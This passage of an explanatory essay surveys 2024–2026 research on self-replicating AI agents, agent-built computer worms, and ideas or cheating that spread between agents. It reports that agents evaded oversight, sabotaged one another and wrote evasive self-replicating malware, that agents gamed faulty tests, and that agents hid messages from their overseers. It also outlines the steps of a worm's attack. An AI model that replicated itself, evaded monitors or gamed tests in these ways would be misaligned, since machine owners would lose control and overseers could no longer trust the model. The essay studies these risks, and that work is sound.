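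Ideas could also spread between agents without any text that asks for copying. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Papadopoulos and colleagues studied in 2026 how misaligned ideas and behaviours spread, and found that the risks are currently easy to mitigate. Weckbecker and colleagues studied a related kind of spread through subliminal associations, which would be much harder to filter.

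Outside laboratories, an obvious place for unplanned replication is a platform where agents read each other's posts, such as Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026. But the same text appearing in many agents' posts would not be enough to show unplanned replication, because people can tell their agents what to post, and agents that run on the same model can produce the same text independently. For example, in several separate runs of a writing workshop for agents described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

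An investigator would have to trace the text from one agent to the next to show copying on such a platform. Showing that no person started it would also require the instructions that the first agent received. An add-on that agents install and recommend to one another raises the same questions, though its author may be easier to identify. The laboratory studies give no estimate of how often any of this happens on real platforms.

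### Tests that ask a model to copy itself

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, had crossed a "red line" by replicating themselves. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of the study, gives their success rates as 50% and 90% respectively, and notes statistical gaps in the study. The models succeeded by getting copies of themselves running on a separate filesystem. These were real copies, but a separate filesystem is much easier to copy to than a stranger's computer.

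A follow-up study from Fudan in March 2025 tested 32 models, of which 11 reportedly copied themselves under certain prompts. It also reported copying without an explicit instruction to copy. If so, the models supplied part of the goal, but a prompt can give a model a reason to copy itself without mentioning copying. For instance, a hypothetical agent ordered to keep a service running at all costs might start a second copy of itself because a backup would help it follow that order.

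The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the skills needed for self-replication separately with RepliBench, a benchmark that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in April 2025. Its 86 tasks cover four areas: obtaining money and computing power, stealing a model's weights, starting a copy on another machine, and staying there for a long time. The researchers concluded that the leading models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. According to AISI, the models were consistently good at obtaining computing power, for example by finding their way around a provider's website, but struggled to install copies and keep them running.

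One RepliBench task, "Recursive Replication", comes very close to the definition of a replicator. An agent has to deploy a copy of itself on another machine, and the copy then has to do the same. The other tasks test only components of replication, and AISI did not claim that a model that passed all of them could replicate from start to finish. If replication took ten independent steps and an agent succeeded at each 90% of the time, it would complete all ten only about 35% of the time.

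Another benchmark, *SOCK* (September 2025), also found significant obstacles to persistent self-replication, including trouble keeping track of context. In all of these benchmarks the tester supplies the goal, so a high score shows that a model can copy itself when asked but gives little evidence about whether it would do so unasked.

### Worms that break into other machines

By 2026 researchers had combined self-copying with hacking. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported its experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Its agent found a flaw in a web application on another machine, took login details, and set up a copy of the model's weights there, with the agent's software and prompt. The larger of two Qwen models succeeded in 6–19% of attempts, and the smaller one in up to 33%. A successful copy could repeat the process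 against a new target.

Palisade also tested two leading models whose weights are not public, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Opus succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%, but they copied Qwen's weights rather than their own. A copy made by an Opus agent therefore ran on Qwen, with the same software and prompt but without Opus's skill, so the 81% rate applies only to the first copy. As a rough illustration, if each agent gets one attempt and the Qwen copy succeeds 33% of the time, the chance of reaching a second copy is 0.81 × 0.33, or about 27%.

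People again seem to have given the agents the goal of copying themselves. The website Live in the Future reports that Palisade explicitly instructed the agents to replicate and that each copy received its parent's prompt.

Experts who spoke to Live Science doubted that such worms were an immediate danger. They said that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a company's monitored network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. This is a good objection for the largest models, but a weaker one for models that fit on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs language models. One of the experts, Watkins, was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up ordinary attacks.

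#### The adaptive worm of June 2026

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm around a model of that size. They did not name the model, but anyone can download it. The worm spread as follows:

1. An agent looked for other machines on the network and for weaknesses in them.
2. It planned an attack on one machine, tried it, and revised the plan if it failed.
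3. Once it had full control, it checked whether the machine could run the model.
4. If the machine had a suitable GPU, the agent installed both the weights and its own software. Otherwise it installed only the software, and the new copy sent its questions to an infected machine that had a GPU.
5. The new copy began looking for targets of its own.

The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines (61.8%) per run and reached up to seven generations. This is replication, because copies made further copies without anyone's help.

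Guan and colleagues also write that the worm took control of 73.8% of the network, but this appears to use the wrong total. The worm gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, which is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities that the worm identified gives 73.8%. The difference is small and does not affect the result for copying.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, puts the success rate of a full attack at about 37%, the product of roughly 80% for finding a weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for copying. The worm could do better over a week because different copies retried the same machine with new plans. If two attempts were independent and each had a 37% chance, at least one would succeed about 60% of the time.

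The network was much easier to attack than a real one, because every target had at least one weakness the worm could exploit and none ran software that would detect or resist an attack. Guan and colleagues chose these conditions to test how the agent reasons about each machine, so the 61.8% is not a forecast for a company network.

The researchers designed the copying and set the goal of compromising as many machines as possible, but they did not write out each attack. The worm looked up published descriptions of three vulnerabilities that became public only after its model's training had ended, and exploited them. It could therefore carry out new attacks after its release without a person writing them, although people had built the lookup system it used. Conficker, by contrast, needed its creators to write every update.

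The copies also differed from one another. A new copy received its parent's knowledge of which targets remained, and the copies shared the passwords they found. After a failed attempt, an agent sometimes rewrote its own code to get around a machine's security controls, although the researchers had not told it to improve itself. The agent chose the edit for its effect, so the change was directed, but it could still contribute to evolution if later copies inherit it.

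David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the study, told Mogensen (2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*) that it was a "wake-up call". He added that defenders could use the same technology to find and fix weaknesses. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* gives companies a reason to test whether their models can enable such worms, but the experts it consulted disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would reduce the risk most, and all of its estimates were highly uncertain.

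### Anthropic's test on cheap devices

On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic argued in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from being able to replicate on household devices such as TV boxes. A worm that spread this way would have no central point to shut off. Their evidence came from several separate experiments.

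In one experiment, a model with 9 billion weights got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In another, the researchers split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. Assuming a decision takes 500 tokens, the boxes would need about 21 minutes for each one. That might still be fast enough for a worm running on boxes whose owners never check them.

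*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers used eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. They put a worm on one machine and gave it the task of finding the others, copying itself to them, and setting up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other downloadable model in the test completed the whole process. With only five trials, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

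The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) collects the main objections. The devices had an open port that required no login, so the worm did not have to break in. For this reason, Zhou and Freeman themselves called the result an upper bound on real-world success. The worm put software and a working model on each device, but GLM-5.2, which made the decisions, ran on a separate server throughout because the emulated devices were too small for it.

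Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, noted that Anthropic's own testing software had started the agents and that they had explicit orders to spread. He concluded that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and showed no self-replication. He is right that it provides no evidence that a model decided to spread by itself. But a program can be a replicator even if someone told it to spread, as Morris did with his worm. The separate server is a bigger problem for the claim of self-replication, because turning it off would have stopped the copying. Zhou and Freeman seem to accept much of this, since Saxton quotes them as saying "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

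Their forecast assumes that small models will keep improving at the historical rate, so that one would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They called this a rough estimate. They also expected the number of devices infected by a worm of this kind to double only every few days. If it doubled every three days, the worm would take a month to spread from one device to about 1,000. At its initial rate, Slammer could do this in about a minute and a half.

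The experiments also included a simple form of inheritance, in which small models could leave notes for later copies. According to Nolan, the first generation set up a model 45% of the time, and the best later generation did so 84% of the time. People designed this way of passing on information, but the models wrote the notes themselves.

### Malware that nobody asked for

The cases closest to unplanned replication come from tests that were not about copying. The Stack reported in May 2025 that, during deliberate stress tests, testers had seen Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 try to write self-propagating worms and leave hidden notes for future instances of itself. These attempts show that a model may try to use replication as a means to another goal, but they don't show that it produced a working worm.

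Anthropic published a more detailed case in August 2026. Its researchers gave three agents, all running the same Claude model, the job of translating a program, each into a different language. None of the agents knew about the others. Over four hours, they came to treat each other as saboteurs. They locked each other out of accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguised their own code as somebody else's. Anthropic describes the results as "increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware".

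The task did not call for copying, so this may be unplanned replication. However, Anthropic's examples are mostly of sabotage and persistence. One agent planned to give its script a new random name at each deployment, to make the script harder to find and kill. In that case the agent makes the copies, so the script is no more a replicator than a file that a user keeps reinstalling. A script would be a replicator if it installed copies of itself that then did the same. Anthropic does not describe any script in enough detail to tell whether it did this.

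Even a clear example would differ from the accidents in earlier malware, because an agent would have designed it, although no person planned it. A faulty copying routine corrupted NPAD, and nobody chose the result. Here an agent wrote the code to win a conflict that people had created by giving incompatible instructions.

The behaviour was also not inevitable. In 98% of runs with Mythos 5, one of the newer models, the agents eventually agreed on a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or were never settled. Anthropic says something it saw in real-world deployment inspired the experiment, but gives no details, so its statement is not evidence that agents have released replicating code outside a laboratory.

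The table compares the main cases. "Intended exact" means that the design called for unchanged copies, not that anyone checked every copy.

| Case | Thing copied | Source of the goal | Whether copies varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris II, March 2024 | Prompt | Researchers | Intended exact |
| Prompt Infection, October 2024 | Prompt | Researchers | Intended exact |
| Fudan studies, December 2024 and March 2025 | Weights and agent software | Researchers' prompts, though reportedly not always an explicit instruction | Intended exact |
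| RepliBench's recursive task, April 2025 | The agent | Test instructions | Intended exact |
| Palisade's experiments, 2026 | Weights, agent software and prompt | Researchers | Yes, if Opus or GPT installed Qwen |
| Adaptive worm, June 2026 | Agent software, plus weights on machines with a suitable GPU | Researchers | Yes, in what they knew and sometimes in their code |
| Conflicting Claude agents, August 2026 | Scripts, with replication not clearly shown | Agents, while pursuing tasks that people had set | One agent planned a new name for each deployment |
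| Anthropic's device test, October 2026 | Agent software and a working model, but not the model in charge | Researchers | Notes differed between generations in a related test |

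## Whether language-model agents make replicators able to evolve

The agent worms that researchers have built mostly passed on what people had written, and none is known to have gained a new way to spread by accident. Agents may still meet the conditions for evolution better than earlier malware did, because a language model can usually work out what an instruction means after its wording has changed, whereas a processor follows damaged code literally.

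Only some parts of a language-model agent change easily, namely the text it reads, such as prompts and notes, and the software around the model. The model's weights are stored in an ordinary file, which the usual checks keep exact, and a random error in that file is very unlikely to add a skill.

| Condition | Machine-code viruses and worms | Word macro viruses | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
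| Changed copies that still spread | About one in nine for one x86 program, probably fewer for small viruses | About half for NPAD, by a rough estimate | Often many when a model rewrites text, unknown for random errors |
| Supply of changes | Very rare copying errors | Frequent errors in Word's copying routine | Frequent rewording, unless the text asks for exact copying |
| Inheritance | Nearly exact | Nearly exact, including the damage | Exact for copied text, otherwise drifting towards the model's habits |
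| Source of new working parts | Almost none | Whole macros from elsewhere | The model can write them |
| Main selection | Scanners, crashes and patches | Scanners and users | Refusals, warnings, owners and model updates |

### Whether changed copies still work

The best evidence about text comes from *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of ideas and goals that spread because the agents that adopt them pass them on. In one test, an infected agent and a clean one could exchange messages for ten turns each. The researchers then erased the conversation, kept the files the agents had written, and connected each newly infected agent to another clean one. One file, SOUL.md, held an agent's standing instructions and became part of its prompt whenever it started.

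In some of these chains, the message changed a great deal but still spread as well as before. One text originally told agents that they depended on American technology, but later copies mentioned only their dependence on a type of processor and the Linux operating system.

The researchers also had a model rewrite four texts that made agents carry out an action, such as running an install script. The new versions spread about as well as the originals, although one did much worse on one model. A machine-code virus needs a purpose-built engine, like Simile's, to survive this much rewriting. But the model was trying to stay close to the originals, so its changes were much less disruptive than random errors. Nobody seems to have measured how many random errors such a text can contain and still spread.

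Tolerance also depends on how easily the original text spreads. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a private imitation of Moltbook and evolved posts that could infect one reader, but the posts that reader then wrote were too diluted to infect anyone else. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, so a barely infectious text could not lose much and still spread.

Models can repair code as well as tolerate changes to it. If a script loses a bracket during copying, the next agent may notice and put it back, so an error that would have ended a line of worms might do no harm. But restoring the original also removes the variation that evolution depends on, so repair helps a replicator survive copying errors without necessarily helping it evolve.

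### How often copies change

Language models routinely reword text. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a preliminary experiment in which 50 agents passed a story along a chain. Periods of exact copying alternated with bursts of change.

Suppose agents change one copy in ten, and half of the changed copies still spread. An agent worm would then need 2,000 copies to produce 100 working variants. Slammer, at the higher network error rate, would have needed about 14 billion copies. Even a slow and expensive agent worm could therefore produce more working variants than a fast worm in machine code.

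### Whether a useful change lasts

A change that helps a text spread is of little use if the next few agents lose it when they reword the text. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 1,800 chains of 50 retellings with six models, which are now old. They measured properties such as length, reading difficulty and toxicity (rude or disrespectful language). Texts that at first differed widely on these measures often became more alike, and the values they approached depended on the model and the task.

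To measure this pull, they fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between 0 and 1, each repetition of the process brings every text closer to I/(1 − s), closing a fraction 1 − s of the remaining distance. For example, suppose reading difficulty is measured in years of schooling, I is 8 and s is 0.2. After one repetition, a text that starts at 20 is at 12, and one that starts at 5 is at 9, so both have moved closer to I/(1 − s), which is 10.

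The slope s is similar to heritability in the breeder's equation because it measures how much of a difference between two texts survives retelling. In the example, only a fifth of the difference is left after 50 retellings. But if each retelling removes the same fraction, about 97% survives each one (0.2^(1/50) ≈ 0.97). Selection at every copy could easily outweigh a loss of about 3%.

The pull was stronger when the task left the model more freedom. Continuing a text changed it more than taking inspiration from it, and rephrasing changed it least. The pull was also stronger on toxicity than on length, and toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero. If newer models behave the same way, repeated rewording may remove the harmful part of a message before the rest.

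Some influences can also persist without any agent repeating the original words. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker and colleagues biased one agent towards a concept with words that had no obvious connection to it. The bias weakened as it passed through a network of six agents but did not disappear.

Instructions to copy a text word for word prevent most of this drift. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that their most successful texts often contained such instructions. However, exact copying stops most useful changes. Agents still face this trade-off, though they can copy most of a text exactly and edit a sentence.

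### What selection would favour

Agents that had the text in SOUL.md, the file they always read, infected 55% of the agents they met, so two meetings each would have been enough to keep it spreading. Agents that stored it in another file infected only 17%, mainly because they often did not try to pass it on, and would have needed six meetings each. Selection should therefore favour texts that make agents save them in SOUL.md.

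Selection should also favour harmless texts. Harmful ones generally spread less well in these experiments, and an owner is more likely to reset an agent that does something conspicuous. Agents with other work to do often forgot about the text, so a text that fitted in with that work might do better.

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested whether selection could improve a text when nobody asked for changes. They passed four texts through 20 generations of agents, with 20 meetings in each generation. Between generations, they kept only the infected agents and deleted every file except SOUL.md. The texts contained instructions to copy them exactly, but agents sometimes edited them anyway.

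All four texts survived. Edited versions of two texts soon died out, and most of the final copies matched the original. Changes accumulated in the other two. The researchers then tested each surviving version in 50 new meetings, and some of them infected agents more often than the original did. Successful edits included softer wording for a command to run something immediately, and a claim that a particular agent had introduced the protocol and could be trusted. Some versions of one text gained a section that encouraged further changes, whereas exact copying took over in Sperl's first long run.

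This seems to be the closest anyone has come to unplanned evolution in a replicator made of text. Copies inherited changes that no one had requested, and some new versions spread better. With only 50 meetings per version, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could be due to chance. People and a model had also designed the original texts. The improved versions were more persuasive, but they spread in the same way as their ancestors and gained no new ability.

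### When a model supplies the changes

Researchers have used language models as a source of variation for several years, mostly to solve problems unrelated to malware. An early example is Evolution through Large Models, by Lehman and colleagues, in which a model trained on code proposed changes to programs. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), this helped programs evolve in new domains, but the system could not rewrite its own method for making improvements. AlphaEvolve, a later system from Google DeepMind, used the same approach to find better methods for scheduling, chip design and matrix multiplication. People supplied the problems and an automatic way to score each solution.

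Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, provide the most useful comparison with earlier malware, because their programs were written in redcode, where nearly all random changes are harmful. Kumar and colleagues asked a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write and modify programs for Core War. They ran a separate search of 1,000 steps against each of 294 programs written by people:

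1. The computer chose a program from an archive.
2. The model received its code and an instruction to make changes that might improve its performance.
3. The new program fought its opponent in a simulator. Its score depended on how long it survived and how many rivals it outlasted.
4. The archive kept the best program found so far for each type of behaviour.

A program that the model wrote in one attempt beat only 1.7% of the human programs on average. After the searches, 89.1% of the human programs lost to at least one evolved program. That figure overstates the strength of individual evolved programs, because each human program was the target of a separate search. A typical evolved program beat or tied with only 27.9% of the human programs.

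A language that tolerates random errors badly can therefore still support evolution well if a model chooses the changes. The main experiments did not include a run with random changes, so they don't show how much the model contributed to the success. People also supplied the opponents, the score, the archive and a redcode manual. The search did worse when the researchers stopped the archive from protecting different kinds of behaviour.

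In longer runs, each new program had to beat its predecessors. Programs from separate runs came to behave more alike, but their code stayed as varied as before, because selection acted on what the programs did rather than how they were written.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system closer to a self-replicator, because its coding agents modify their own code. A changed agent can become the parent of further agents, so if it becomes better at writing code, later changes may also be better. But people wrote the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents, and the agents cannot alter them. Later work has relaxed some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions two systems that can also edit their procedure for making changes, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that changes its own tools while it works on a task.

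Papadopoulos and colleagues used a similar method to create their texts. They asked Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model, to improve the best texts in each generation, and scored the new texts by how well those texts spread through two meetings. They chose Kimi because Claude models refused to help. In all of these systems, people set the goal or the test of success, and usually both. The models greatly improved the supply of useful changes, but they were not competing to leave copies on other people's machines.

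### Cheating that spread without a designer

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a behaviour that spread even though the instructions forbade it. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test that any correct code would fail. They could honestly fail the test or report it, or they could cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

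Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Their instructions were that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In the first round, when the record was empty and the agents had no example to copy, 33% of them cheated. Later, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

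In a larger experiment, Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours. In the networks where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across all the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Each cheat could lead to more cheats, so the behaviour came close to being a replicator, but it lacked inheritance. In an earlier experiment with single agents, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, and agents may have passed on little more than the idea that cheating was possible or allowed. Demonstrating heritable variation would require evidence that an agent's cheat resembled the one it had seen more than it resembled other cheats.

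The cheating also did not persist reliably. Among agents that went straight on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

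Some of the cheating had causes other than copying. All the agents faced the same faulty test, so they could cheat for the same reason without copying one another. When Vaid showed agents six honest teammates whose code had failed, 14% cheated, compared with none of the agents given an empty record.

This makes an incident at OpenAI in 2026 hard to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes how OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations. The agents used file names as a hidden message board, and one cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing it, and the agents eventually set it up again. They may have inherited the idea from earlier messages, but similar agents with the same task could have reinvented it. The foundation adds that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking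 for ways to cheat, so the messages may have had less influence than they seem to.

### Obstacles to evolution among agents

A replicator that varies usefully still won't evolve for long if it keeps dying out, and text that spreads among agents currently seems to die out. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million Moltbook posts made up to 18 March 2026. They found about 2,000 that looked like attempts to start self-spreading ideas, but no clear case of sustained spread from agent to agent. In the most prominent case, seven synchronised bots made most of the posts, and other agents stopped soon after the bots did. Posts about a mock religion, Crustafarianism, continued slightly longer without their main author, though people may have helped to spread them.

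Models' refusals do much to limit the spread of replicators in the laboratory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted self-spreading text from its own SOUL.md and warned the other agent. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's trials in which it could see a cheat that had been accepted. A short warning about self-spreading ideas also protected Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried more than 150 texts against this warning over 15 generations of evolution, and none spread beyond one agent. The texts that worked elsewhere had to ask openly for further copies, which is what the warning described.

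But more capable models do not always refuse. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. People can also remove the safeguards from a downloadable model, so a worm that carries such a model does not depend on whether the agents it meets comply.

Monitors should work better against reworded text than scanners did against polymorphic viruses, because a monitor based on a language model can recognise many different wordings of an instruction to spread. The monitor could share the agents' weaknesses if it runs on the same model as they do, which is why the Cooperative AI Foundation recommends using a different one.

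Hardware and accounts also limit the number of copies of a full agent, and a provider that closes a single account may stop every copy that uses it. Text that infects existing agents doesn't need its own hardware or accounts because the agents' owners pay for the computing, but the owners may notice the extra use. These limits make large outbreaks less likely, but they are a weaker argument against evolution, because frequent changes can produce many variants from a fairly small number of copies.

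Central updates could be more disruptive. When a provider changes its model, it changes the environment of every agent that uses it, much as Office 97 did for Word viruses. A text that had adapted to the old model might stop working everywhere at once. Before the update, however, sharing a model can help a replicator, because a text that persuades one agent will probably persuade many others. Downloaded models change only when their users replace them.

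Brittle instructions and a shortage of changes are much smaller obstacles for language-model agents than for machine code. The main difficulty for agents is staying in circulation long enough for improvements to accumulate.

### Whether a deliberate change is undirected

For evolution, a change counts as directed towards spreading if the process that produced it took its effect on spreading into account. This is true even if no person was involved, and it doesn't depend on whether the model is somebody or really has purposes.

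By this test, a model that drops a sentence while summarising makes an undirected change. Models tend towards familiar wording, so the change is not random, but it is not aimed at helping the text spread. An agent makes a directed change when it softens a command because the next agent might otherwise refuse.

Some cases fall in between. In one conversation from *Mind Viruses*, an agent agreed to pass on a text but added a note about its own choice to do so. If the agent added the note to be honest, and that honesty happened to persuade the next agent, the change helped the text spread but wasn't made for that purpose. Similarly, some users who edited macro viruses to disable them accidentally left working variants.

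An agent's explanation of why it made a change may not be reliable. A better test would compare two groups of agents that copy the same text, and give only one group a reason to help it spread. If changes that helped the text spread were more common in that group, at least some of them would have been directed. Nobody seems to have run this test with self-spreading text.

If an agent deliberately writes itself a new way to spread, the new version is not wild-evolved malware, though it could still be unplanned replication. Selection could act on that version in the usual way but, as Godfrey-Smith allowed, selection might explain less of the result.

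The design reading would still be true in one sense, since a designer would have made the improvement. But that designer could be part of the replicator, so improvements would no longer require a programmer. The design reading would then give much less reason to expect replicators to stay as their authors wrote them.

Directed change also weakens comparisons with older malware. Suppose one working variant in 1,000 is an improvement when changes are accidental, but one in ten when a capable model chooses them. A hundred working variants would then contain an average of 0.1 improvements if the changes were accidental and 10 if a model chose them. The absence of wild-evolved malware is some evidence about the rate for accidental changes, but almost none about the rate for a model's changes, which depends on the model's skill and whether it will help.
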